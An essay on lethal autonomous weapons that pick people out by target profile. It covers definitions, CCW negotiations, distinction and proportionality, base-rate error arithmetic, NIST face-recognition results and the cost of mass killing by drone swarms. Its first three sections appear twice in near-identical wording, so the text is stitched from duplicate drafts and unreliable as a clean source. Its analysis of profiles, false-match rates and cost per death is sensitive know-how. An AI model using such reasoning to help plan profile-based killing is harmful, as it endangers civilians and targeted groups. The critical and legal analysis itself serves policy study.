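# Autonomous weapons that could kill large numbers of people by profile, and whether they should count as non-conventional weapons

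## What autonomous weapons are and where the worry about mass killing began

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its sensors collect data, and it attacks when the data match a stored description called the target profile. The profile may describe an incoming missile or a type of tank. It may also describe people, which has alarmed campaigners and many AI researchers. If nobody has to approve each attack, a few people might be able to order a very large number of them. Some of those researchers argue that small, cheap weapons of this kind would amount to weapons of mass destruction, a label usually kept for nuclear, chemical and biological arms. Others doubt that the weapons could kill on that scale, or think the label would be wrong even if they could.

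### A definition by function

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it does, much more than on its shape or how sophisticated its software is. The Turkish news outlet Anews noted in a November 2026 explainer that many military drones are not autonomous, and that some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence. The crudest example is a landmine, whose target is whoever steps on it. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) list landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home in on radar among the systems that fit the usual definition and have existed for decades.

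In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares an autonomous weapon to a chess program. People write and start the program, but they do not choose its moves, and it soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before. An autonomous weapon likewise acts on what its camera records after launch, which its operator could not know in advance. The operator may therefore not know whom or what it will strike, or when or where.

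A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon because a person, who may be on another continent, still picks the target and decides to fire.

Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition, though less clearly. Journalists have reported that the Israeli military used two such systems in Gaza, Lavender and The Gospel, to produce lists of people and objects to attack. The Romanian outlet Prompt Media, in *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), warns against confusing these systems with autonomous weapons, since they help identify targets but do not carry out attacks. It also reports the worry that operators may come to approve a computer's suggestions automatically. An officer who does that exercises little judgement but still has to act before anyone dies, which puts some limit on the pace of killing that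 an autonomous weapon does not have.

### People in, on and out of the loop

Writers on the subject classify weapons by a person's role in the "loop" that runs from finding a target to striking it. A weapon with a human in the loop does nothing until a person acts. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a pistol that fires once for each pull of the trigger. A weapon with a human on the loop makes some decisions itself, but a person can step in. The entry's example is a self-aiming rifle, which may choose when to shoot once a person has picked the target. A weapon with the human out of the loop selects and attacks targets by itself after activation, as a sentry gun does when it fires at anything moving within its area.

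The sentry gun also has an off switch, so its owner might still count as being on the loop. The entry describes the difference as one of degree. It calls on-the-loop weapons "semi-autonomous", while the US Department of Defense counts a weapon with a supervising operator as autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further input from that operator.

The American usage is more helpful for the question of mass killing, because what matters most is whether the weapon waits for a person before each attack. A supervisor's power to intervene is useful only if the supervisor has enough time and attention to use it. The entry makes this point about two defensive systems, the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which may allow human control but operate faster than any person can monitor and react. One person supervising a thousand weapons at once would be even less able to intervene.

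### Why the definition is still in dispute

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) still lists the definition among the main disagreements.

Agreeing on a definition is hard partly because governments have an interest in the outcome. The definition settles what any future rule would cover, so a government that defines autonomous weapons narrowly enough can promise to renounce them without giving anything up. Lundgren and Wood give the example of the UK Ministry of Defence, which in 2017 defined autonomous systems as those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a standard that no existing weapon came near. In the same document, the ministry declared that the UK had no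 fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. It has since softened the wording.

But the definition would be hard to write even if every government were candid. Lundgren and Wood sort the proposed definitions into two groups. Under the first, which they call the standard view, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human input. The US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch share this view. Lundgren and Wood find it too broad, because read literally it covers an army dog, and perhaps a chatbot that picks out foreign citizens online and sends them propaganda. It also has a gap, because a weapon that has broken down can't select or engage targets, so a rule worded this way might not cover it.

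The demanding view adds conditions, and Lundgren and Wood's main example is a 2022 definition by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard. It requires a weapon to be able to change its own internal states to achieve a goal, and the weapon may also be able to change the rules that govern those changes. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could properly test such a weapon in advance, so using it would be illegal from the outset and the definition would settle the debate before it began. This seems to me too hasty a reading of Taddeo and Blanchard, who make the ability to change the rules optional.

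## What autonomous weapons are and where the worry about mass killing began

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It attacks when data from its sensors match a stored description, called a target profile. The profile may describe an incoming missile, a type of tank, or people. The use of profiles that describe people has alarmed campaigners and many AI researchers, because if nobody has to approve each attack, a handful of people might be able to order a very large number of them. Some of those researchers argue that small, cheap weapons of this kind would amount to weapons of mass destruction, a label usually kept for nuclear, chemical and biological arms. Others doubt that the weapons could kill on that scale, or think the label would be wrong even if they could.

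### A definition by function

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it does, while its shape and the sophistication of its software matter little. A November 2026 explainer by the Turkish news outlet Anews noted that some military drones are not autonomous and that some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence. A landmine is the crudest example of an autonomous weapon, since it "selects" its target by exploding when someone steps on it. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) lists landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home in on radar among the systems that fit the usual definition and have existed for decades.

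In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares an autonomous weapon to a chess program. People write the program and start it, but they do not choose its moves, and it soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before. An autonomous weapon likewise acts on camera images that its operator could not have known at launch, so the operator may not know whom or what it will strike, or when or where.

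A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon because a person, possibly on another continent, still picks the target and decides to fire.

Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition, though less clearly. Journalists have reported that the Israeli military used Lavender and The Gospel in Gaza to draw up lists of people and pick out military objectives. The Romanian outlet Prompt Media, in *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), warns against confusing these systems with autonomous weapons, since they help to identify targets but do not carry out attacks. It also reports concern that operators may come to approve a computer's suggestions automatically. An officer who does that exercises little judgement but still has to act before anyone dies, which puts some limit on the pace of killing that autonomous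 weapons do not have.

### People in, on and out of the loop

Writers on the subject classify weapons by a person's role in the "loop" that runs from finding a target to striking it. With a human in the loop, the weapon does nothing until a person acts. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a pistol that fires once for each pull of the trigger. With a human on the loop, the machine makes some decisions itself, but a person can step in. The entry's example is a self-aiming rifle, which may choose when to shoot once a person has picked the target. With the human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets by itself, as a sentry gun does when it fires at anything moving within its area.

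The sentry gun also has an off switch, which might put its owner back on the loop. The entry says the difference is one of degree, and usage varies. The entry calls on-the-loop weapons "semi-autonomous", while the US Department of Defense counts a weapon with a supervising operator as autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further input from that operator.

The American usage is more helpful for the question of mass killing because what matters most is whether the weapon waits for a person before each attack. A supervisor's power to intervene depends on having the time and attention to use it. According to the entry, two defensive systems, the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, may allow human control, but no person can monitor and react as fast as the machine. One supervisor watching a thousand weapons at once would be even less able to intervene.

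### Why the definition is still in dispute

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) still lists how to define these weapons among the main disagreements.

Part of the trouble with defining autonomous weapons is that governments have an interest in the result. A definition settles what any future rule would cover, so a government that defines these weapons narrowly enough can renounce them without giving anything up. Lundgren and Wood give the example of the UK Ministry of Defence, which in 2017 defined autonomous systems as those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a very high bar. In the same document, the ministry declared that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons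 and did not intend to develop any. It has since softened the wording.

But the definition would be hard to write even if every government were candid. Lundgren and Wood sort the proposals into two groups. One is what they call the standard view, shared by the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, that a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human input. They find this too broad because, read literally, it covers an army dog, and perhaps a chatbot that picks out foreign citizens online and sends them propaganda. It might also miss a weapon that has broken down, since such a weapon cannot select or engage targets.

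More demanding definitions add conditions. Lundgren and Wood's main example is the one Taddeo and Blanchard published in 2022, which requires a weapon to be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal and allows that it may also be able to change the rules that govern those changes. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could properly test such a weapon in advance, so using it would be illegal from the outset and the definition would settle the debate before it began. The objection is fair against definitions that require a weapon to rewrite its own rules, but it applies less well to this one, which makes that ability optional.

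Lundgren and Wood propose a short base definition that is close to the standard view but limited to machines and to what they can do when working properly. Users then add whatever their purpose requires, such as the degree of autonomy or whether the weapon operates in a swarm. An important addition here is whether the weapon is anti-personnel, which Lundgren and Wood want distinguished because machines are generally less reliable at assessing human beings and whether they are combatants. A weapon built to attack vehicles or missiles can rely on the object's distinctive markers.

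Diplomats have partly agreed on a definition. In December 2025 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS was working from a draft, *Rolling text* (2025), which described an autonomous weapon as a combination of one or more weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Under the draft, a weapon would still count if a human operator had set the parameters of the target, as a commander does by writing a profile.

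States disagreed even about the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, records that Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, Switzerland and others thought it unnecessary, because the law of armed conflict does not classify weapons by lethality and because death is an effect of using a weapon rather than a property of it. The word stayed, and in the passage that Lundgren and Wood quote, the report that the experts adopted in September 2026 refers to systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood think this wording is also too broad, since debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground. Russell, by contrast, leaves antimissile systems out of the discussion because their targets are not human.

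Before the adoption, the group's chair put some understandings on record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He called the text a "working characterization" and said that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished between a specific group of targets that the attackers have identified, such as one enemy formation, and a category within which the system decides what to attack. The characterization still covers a weapon that chooses its targets from a category. On that reading, it clearly covers a weapon sent to find and kill anyone who fits a profile.

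States now have a common description of autonomous weapons, but it is non-binding, and in the same session Turkey said it was descriptive and did not prejudge future understandings. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained that the text had been weakened late in the talks, and Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the definition appeared to be among the parts affected. In November 2026 the CCW's member states gave the experts two more years to work on an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

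### Distinction and proportionality

Autonomous weapons already come under international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Two of its duties recur throughout the debate.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. They therefore may not use a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective. Using a weapon that always hits the person it was sent to kill still violates the principle whenever that person is a civilian.

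Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose a weapon correctly recognises an enemy officer on a crowded bus. The rule of distinction permits an attack on the officer, but someone still has to weigh the officer's importance against the lives of the passengers, and a different officer or an emptier bus could change the answer. Recognition software does not do this weighing, and people disagree about whether any machine could, now or later.

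The GGE on LAWS draft states that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A commander who activates an autonomous weapon must therefore be able to foresee its effects well enough to judge them, which is harder when the weapon determines the time, place and victim of an attack.

### From toy guns to *Slaughterbots*

The early campaign against autonomous weapons was mostly about the risk that they would fail to distinguish civilians from combatants. In February 2013 Human Rights Watch wrote to Russell asking for his support. It raised the possibility that a robot might shoot children playing with toy guns, and argued that robots would lack the compassion that can keep a soldier from killing civilians. A UN report that year warned that such weapons might be indiscriminate. These concerns helped bring about the first CCW discussion in 2014.

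Russell came to think that emphasizing accidents was a strategic mistake because it invited an obvious reply. The American and British delegations argued that better target recognition would make attacks more precise and spare civilians. He answers that the delegations assume armies will use autonomous weapons much as they use drones today. Other parties might use them more often and against other targets, so the total harm could rise even as the error rate fell. For example, a weapon that makes half as many mistakes per attack but carries out ten times as many attacks makes five times as many mistakes.

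While preparing to address the CCW in 2015, he asked what kind of weapon AI would make possible, and the answer troubled him more than the risk of mistakes. Without a human crew, he reasoned, a weapon can be far smaller and cheaper than a tank or an attack helicopter. Manufacturers could then produce it in bulk, and he imagines a million in one shipping container. Since no weapon needs its own supervisor, someone could launch them all at once. The number of deaths would then depend on how many weapons the attacker had bought rather than on how many soldiers were willing to fire.

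Russell calls the endpoint "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". Their selectivity is part of the threat. He writes that a programmed swarm could kill all the males between 12 and 60 in a city, or all the members of a religious group, and leave the buildings standing. He also stresses that the killing could grow gradually from ten victims to a hundred thousand without crossing any threshold comparable to the first use of a nuclear bomb. He labels the shipping-container scenario speculative, and it leaves out what defenders would do.

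An open letter calling for a ban followed in July 2015, signed by 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people. Russell then helped make a short film, *Slaughterbots*, with money from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. The film was meant to reach a wider public and to replace the images of the Terminator that newspapers used to illustrate the subject. He showed it at the CCW in November 2017.

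The film lasts about eight minutes and tells two stories. In one, the head of an arms company demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and kills the person it was sent for. Customers can target named individuals or a whole class of people, such as everyone in a certain uniform. He boasts that a $25 million order could kill half a city, though the film never shows an attack on that scale. In the other story, unknown attackers use the drones against members of the US Congress and student activists in several countries, all selected by preset criteria.

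Many of Russell's colleagues in AI mistook the executive's presentation for a real one. The Russian ambassador angrily asked why the meeting was discussing science fiction, and said that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Military analysts soon disputed the film's realism in more detail.

Russell's phrase combines two claims. The first is that a few people could kill thousands this way, and evidence about cost, reliability and defences can bear on it. The second is that such a weapon belongs with nuclear, chemical and biological arms, which is a question of law and classification. Russell calls it "self-evident" that anything that lets one person type a command and wipe out a million people is a weapon of mass destruction. He takes the feasibility for granted and assumes that the death toll alone determines the category. Either assumption could be wrong even if the other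 were right. The weapons might prove capable of mass killing and still be conventional in law, or states might ban them outright although no one had shown that they could kill on such a scale.

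## How a target profile picks out people, and how often it errs

Russell's imagined swarm, programmed to kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city, would be selective only if its software could tell those people from everyone else. No sensor measures age or allegiance directly, so the software would have to infer them from camera images, heat readings or radio signals. The number of people killed by mistake would depend as much on who was within range as on the quality of the software.

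### From profile to attack

*Target profiles* (2020), a paper by Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises weapons, describes a target profile as a pattern of sensor data that represents the target. Designers first choose features that the intended targets share, then find proxies for them, which are things a sensor can measure that usually accompany those features. Existing weapons use weight, the shape of a heat source, and acoustic and radar signatures. A profile of people might use the outline of a rifle or the geometry of a face. A classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, scores how well each set of readings fits the profile, and the weapon attacks if the score passes a threshold.

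Setting the threshold means choosing which mistakes to accept. If the owner raises it, the weapon attacks fewer bystanders but misses more of its intended targets. Lowering it does the opposite. Both kinds of mistake could disappear only if every target scored higher than every bystander, which is unlikely because both are people.

Weapons without software also have target profiles. A common type of anti-personnel mine explodes under a load of more than about 10 kilograms, whether the load is a soldier, a child or a goat. An anti-vehicle mine might need 150 kilograms, so fewer things set it off. Article 36 uses these mines to distinguish the targets that designers intend from the larger set of things that match the profile, and argues that a commander has to understand everything in that set before using the weapon. However, if designers narrow the profile, a real target may fail to match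 it.

The user of such a weapon also gives up the choice of exactly where and when it strikes, which leaves what Article 36 (2019) calls a "window of uncertainty". Suppose a commander sends out a weapon to attack armed men in one district for six hours. The first match might be a sniper on a roof at noon or a shopkeeper guarding his door with a shotgun at dusk, and the commander can't know who will be standing next to him.

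*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), concludes from this that before activating the weapon, the commander must judge whether every strike that could occur, anywhere in the area and at any point in the period, would be lawful. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits, including limits on the types of target.

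Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, doubts that anyone could finish verifying a target when the weapon is activated, because he reads the duty to verify as applying to the particular person or object that the weapon will hit. A commander may know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets in general without knowing whether a sensor has found a launcher or a lorry. If Sari is right, part of the checking has to happen after launch, and the software has to do it where no person is watching. The software's error rate would then bear directly on whether an attack was lawful.

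### Five kinds of profile

Profiles of people fall into roughly five kinds, though a designer could combine them.

The simplest target profile describes any human body. A sensor measures heat, movement, outline or weight, and the designer infers that a person is there. That inference is often right, but it doesn't establish whether the person is a soldier. For that, the user relies on the choice of location, as when an army points a sentry gun at a closed border strip and assumes that anyone inside is hostile. The gun also shoots refugees who wander in and soldiers trying to surrender.

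A profile can instead describe a role. The camera detects a uniform, or an object held like a rifle, and the designer infers that the person is a fighter. But hunters and guards carry guns, and many fighters wear no uniform. Medics may wear an enemy uniform and carry light weapons without losing their protection, as Article 36 points out in a 2019 policy note. Automated Decision Research's briefing *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023), published by the Stop Killer Robots campaign, cites a concern that a weapon might treat disabled civilians' assistive devices as a threat.

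The campaign page *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* warns of profiles based on perceived age, gender, race, ethnicity or religious dress. These traits are "perceived" because the software guesses a person's group from the skin tone, face shape, height and clothing that a camera records. Ethnicity and faith depend on descent, belief and how people see themselves, so members of different groups can look alike, and a headscarf is not proof of what its wearer believes. Even a correct guess would give no legal ground for an attack, because belonging to such a group does not make anyone a combatant. Neither the errors nor the law would necessarily deter someone planning genocide, who might not care how many people outside the target group died by mistake.

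When the profile is a list of named people, the software identifies them by how closely each face it sees resembles stored photographs. It may mistake a stranger or the target's brother for the target. It may also correctly identify somewho should never have been on the list, an error that better face recognition would not prevent.

The last kind of profile describes a pattern of behaviour or data, such as where a phone travels, whom its owner calls and which buildings the owner visits. The designer infers that people have a hostile role if their habits resemble those of known fighters, but a fighter's driver, doctor or cousin may have much the same habits.

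American drone crews used patterns of this kind in "signature strikes", attacking groups of men whose names they did not know but who had characteristics the attackers associated with terrorist activity. People took part before and during every strike, so these were not autonomous attacks, but Article 36 treats them as a forerunner because critics objected to the profiling itself. Critics said that the categories did not match the legal definition of a person whom an army may attack, that the evidence that a given man fitted them was thin, and that they counted against civilian men of "military age" in particular. All of these objections would still apply if a weapon did the same job without a crew, and nobody would be there to notice a mistake.

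### Combatant status as a judgement

Article 36 argues that combatant status is not a feature in the way height or clothing is. The law allows attacks on members of the armed forces and on members of organised armed groups who have a continuous combat function. It allows attacks on civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and an attacker who is in doubt must presume that a person is protected. Applying terms like "direct part" requires judgement about the particular circumstances. Detecting a firearm would therefore not be enough to make its carrier a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location.

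The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he wants them for himself, but if he is stealing them for the enemy, he is a lawful target for as long as he takes part in hostilities. On camera the two thefts could look identical. A person's status can also change within seconds. In sensor data, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to shoulder it, and a wounded soldier may move towards the enemy line to get medical care. States also disagree on whether a white flag means surrender or only a wish to negotiate.

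A defender of autonomous weapons could reply that soldiers can't see motives either, and that they too sometimes shoot people who are surrendering. Software might also improve, and Article 36 itself accepts that future profiles could model some of the context. But in its policy note it dismisses the hope that better technology will solve the problem as an "imaginary techno-fix", because applying the law is not a computation. That argument doesn't show that no machine could ever do better than a frightened young soldier at a checkpoint, which is an empirical question. It is more persuasive as an objection to profiles, because a profile fixes in advance which signs will count, whereas the soldier can shout a warning, wait, or notice something that nobody thought to list.

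An army could avoid much of the difficulty by clearing everyone but the enemy from the area. But Article 36 warns that people who turn up inside the zone may then have to show they are not targets, although the law puts the burden on the attacker. If an army gave medics badges that its weapons could read, a medic without one would have the same legal protection but might well be shot.

### Why most matches can be wrong

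Even if a profile described lawful targets perfectly, a weapon that scored very well in tests could attack mostly the wrong people. Suppose it scans 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 fit the profile, and it flags 99% of those who fit and 1% of those who do not. It correctly flags 990 people and wrongly flags 9,990 of the other 999,000. If it attacks everyone it flags, about ten of every eleven victims are bystanders.

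This happens because there are so many more bystanders than targets. Let *p* be the share of the people scanned who fit, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-match rate. The share of flagged people who fit is then

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When targets are rare and the detection rate is high, the share of flagged people who fit the profile depends almost entirely on how *f* compares with *p*. In the example, *f* was ten times *p*. If better software cuts the false-match rate to 0.01%, it wrongly flags only about 100 people, and about 91% of those flagged fit the profile. But if only 10 of the million people fit the profile instead of 1,000, the share falls back to about 9% with the same software.

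The calculations also assume that the weapon scans each person once. A drone that films a street for an hour may compare the same face with its profile hundreds of times. If the comparisons were independent, 100 of them at a false-match rate of 0.01% would give each bystander a nearly 1% chance of being flagged. Repeated scans would raise the real risk by less than this, because software that tells two people apart once will usually do so again.

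High error rates make it much harder to kill a few people in a crowd without killing many others, but they hardly hinder killing a large share of a city's population. Russell's profile of males between 12 and 60 might cover 300,000 of a million inhabitants. With the worse software, which has a 1% false-match rate, the weapon would flag 297,000 people who fit the profile and 7,000 who do not, so about 98% of those flagged would fit. The mistakes would actually cluster at the edges of the profile, among boys of ten and men in their sixties.

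By the same arithmetic, a weapon's battlefield results are a poor guide to how it would perform in a town. If nearly everyone in a trench is a soldier, even mediocre software will mostly hit soldiers there.

### Face recognition in the NIST tests

Face recognition has better public measurements than most other ways of picking out people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms from developers around the world on large, private collections of photographs. Grother (2026) explains in *Face Recognition* that an algorithm turns each photograph into a template, a set of numbers that represents the face, and then scores the similarity of two templates. The system's owner sets the threshold above which a score counts as a match.

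A one-to-one comparison checks whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. A one-to-many search looks for one face in a whole database. Grother distinguishes two ways of running such a search. In an investigation, the system returns a list of candidates for a person to review. In "lights out" identification, which an autonomous weapon with a list of faces would use, the system makes the identification without human review.

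The best algorithms rarely fail to match faces in good photographs. In February 2023, an algorithm from the company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of faces in a test with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) claimed first place in the latest NIST mugshot tests and a cut of more than 40% in its errors on visa and border photographs since its 2025 entry. These are the vendor's own claims, and the percentage fall does not show how many errors remain.

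Grother says that a face search will succeed 100% of the time if the algorithm is a recent and leading one, the reference photograph is not too old, the image is unmanipulated and of reasonable quality, and the person is in the database. But nearly everyone a weapon scanned in a city would be missing from its target list. For them, the important measure is how often the software wrongly matches them to someone on it.

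That rate varies between groups of people. In 2019 NIST published a study of nearly 200 face recognition algorithms, tested on more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. Most of the algorithms showed demographic differences. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that in one-to-many searches of 1.6 million American mugshots, false positives were more common for African American women. Some algorithms did not show this effect, and the most equitable were also among the most accurate.

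Some newer results still show large differences by country of birth. In June 2026 Grother presented false-match rates for one algorithm that compared pairs of different men aged 20 to 35, using the same threshold worldwide. The algorithm wrongly matched pairs born in Poland once in 24,000 comparisons. The rate was about fifteen times as high for pairs born in Vietnam (1 in 1,600) and pairs born in Ghana (1 in 1,550).

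Each name added to the list adds another chance of a false match. Suppose a weapon used this algorithm and threshold with a list of 100 young men, and scanned a million other young men from the same country. If the comparisons were independent, it would wrongly match about 4,200 of them if they were Polish and about 62,500 if they were Ghanaian. A stricter threshold would lower both numbers, but the weapon would miss more of the men on the list, and the gap between the countries might remain. These figures are only illustrative, since NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that some one-to-many algorithms do not work as a series of one-to-one comparisons.

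According to NIST, false matches occur mainly because some people look alike, and they happen even with excellent photographs. One possible reason that false-match rates differ between groups is that developers trained the algorithm on too few faces from some of them. Failures to recognise someone depend much more on the quality of the picture, for instance when poor lighting leaves a dark-skinned face underexposed. If a weapon fails to recognise a target, it spares him, but a false match may kill a stranger. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* says that face recognition has higher error rates for women and people of colour. That is true of many algorithms, but the danger a particular weapon poses to a group depends on its own false-match rate for that group.

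### From good photographs to moving sensors

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) cautions that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. A drone would film people from above and at a distance, in whatever light there was, while both the drone and the people were moving.

Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the range of conditions in which face recognition can be expected to work. It covers lighting, blur, resolution, expression, anything that hides part of the face, and the angle of the head. One of his slides limits the head's turn or tilt to about five degrees from straight ahead, but good algorithms now tolerate much more. Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery of 12 million other people, and in 2026 some algorithms ranked it first when he searched with a photograph of his head turned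 90 degrees. This test involved one man who was in the database, so it doesn't show how often such photographs are matched to the wrong person.

Some of Grother's other results suggest that a bad image can produce a false match, which could lead a weapon to attack the wrong person. As a head turns away from the camera, the software misses more true matches and makes more false ones. When he shrank a face to 32 by 24 pixels, roughly what a camera might record from far away, the software scored a comparison with the wrong person highly. A weapon whose makers set its threshold using portrait photographs could therefore attack more strangers than the tests would predict.

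Old software adds to the errors. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match a pair of photographs of John Lennon that algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched strongly. Grother advises owners to update their systems regularly, which is easier for a border agency than for an army with thousands of weapons in storage. The remaining causes of error he lists include long-term ageing, childhood, very poor image quality and injury, which would be common in a city under attack.

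A separate NIST evaluation, Face in Video 2024, covers searches involving people who are not cooperating, which comes closer to a weapon's task than matching mugshots does. But the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime, because war adds sources of error such as hacking, enemy deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons.

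## Whether removing the human operator makes mass killing cheap

A weapon that often mistakes strangers for its targets can still kill a great many people, so Russell's case that autonomous weapons threaten mass killing depends more on their number than on their accuracy. Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, was already asking whether they would be the next weapons of mass destruction, and he has made much the same argument several times since. It has four steps:

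1. An autonomous weapon needs no individual supervision after launch.
2. The size of an attack therefore depends only on how many weapons the attackers can buy, transport and launch.
3. Each weapon can be cheap.
4. So a few people could kill as many as a weapon of mass destruction would.

In June 2023, Stuart Russell told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that a small group could launch as many weapons as it could afford, perhaps tens of thousands or conceivably millions, with the lethal effect of a hydrogen bomb (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He imagined that each weapon might cost as little as a landmine, about £6. An earlier article by Russell, Tegmark and Walsh in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* made the much smaller and more believable claim that cheap micro-robots could anonymously kill thousands.

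The first step is true by definition, but the second doesn't follow as strictly as Russell suggests. In an article quoted in the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), he, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark called scalability an "inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". But autonomy by itself removes only one limit on the number of attacks. Whether mass killing then becomes cheap depends on how much that limit was keeping the number down.

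### What supervision costs

Suppose that software proposes 10,000 attacks and a person has to review each one before it goes ahead. At two minutes per review, the work takes 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours, so 42 people could finish it in one eight-hour shift. In general, the attackers need

*nt* / *T*

reviewers, where *n* is the number of attacks, *t* the time each review takes and *T* the time available.

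Reviewing 10,000 attacks at two minutes each would take only 42 people working one eight-hour shift. If they fell into the habit of approving everything in 20 seconds, seven would be enough. A million attacks at two minutes each would take about 4,170 reviewers for the same shift. A state could probably find that many, but a band of conspirators could not.

Attackers need far more reviewers when they have little time. If all 10,000 attacks had to happen within ten minutes, before people could take shelter, each reviewer could handle only five, so the attackers would need 2,000 reviewers. Flying all the weapons by hand at once would take 10,000 pilots. Autonomy removes the need for reviewers and pilots however large the attack, so it helps attackers most when an attack is both huge and sudden, or when few people are willing to take part. In a plot with 42 reviewers, any of them might refuse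 or tell somebody, which could be a greater obstacle than their wages.

Two minutes may be optimistic for a reviewer in a real battle. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drones and unconventional weapons, cites research that found that controlling many drones is mentally demanding and that errors have serious consequences. He also cites a 2017 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which about a third of the US Air Force drone operators in a focus group showed signs of burnout. He concludes that giving each attack drone its own operator would be infeasible in a swarm of tens or hundreds of thousands. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), he compares the operator to a security guard, who can watch 50 video feeds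 only because nothing is happening in the corridors.

Removing the operator also removes the need for a radio link. Kallenborn told a U.S. Army War College podcast that jamming is a common defence against drones because they typically rely on a signal from the operator. A weapon that chooses its own targets could keep operating without that signal, so armies have a reason to want autonomy even if they have plenty of pilots.

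### What remains when the reviewer goes

Someone still has to manufacture the weapons and get them close to the victims, and the weapons still have to work. If each weapon kills at most one person, the number of deaths is roughly

*N* × *a* × *b* × *c*,

where *N* is the number launched, *a* the share that arrive in working order, *b* the share of those that find someone to attack, and *c* the share of those attacks that kill.

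Autonomy raises *N*, the number of weapons a small group can manage at once, but it may lower the other three terms. Russell himself told the Lords committee that at small scale human pilots will be more effective "at least for the foreseeable future". An attacker who replaces pilots with software may therefore need more weapons to kill the same number of people.

The total cost depends on the price of each weapon and on the share of weapons that kill someone, which is *a* × *b* × *c*. The table gives the cost of 10,000 deaths under different assumptions. The £6 price is Russell's, and the other numbers are illustrative.

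| Share of weapons that kill someone | Weapons needed | Cost at £6 each | Cost at £500 each | Cost at £5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20,000 | £120,000 | £10 million | £100 million |
| 10% | 100,000 | £600,000 | £50 million | £500 million |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | £6 million | £500 million | £5 billion |

These totals range from the price of a small flat to that of a large warship, so calling the weapons "cheap" is not very informative unless we know both numbers.

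The £6 price is hard to believe. A landmine only has to lie in place until someone steps on it, but a flying weapon that searches for people needs motors, a battery, a camera and a computer. Kallenborn expects production costs to rise as drones gain range, larger payloads and better control software, and says this might cancel some of the strategic value of using many of them. The arms executive's price in *Slaughterbots* was also optimistic. Killing half of a city of a million people for $25 million allows $50 per death, so each weapon could cost no more than $50 if every one succeeded, or $5 if one in ten did.

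Keeping drones cheap also limits their range. The small drones in current swarms do not fly far, according to Kallenborn, so someone has to carry them most of the way to the target. Russell's shipping container could do this only if it reached the right city unopened.

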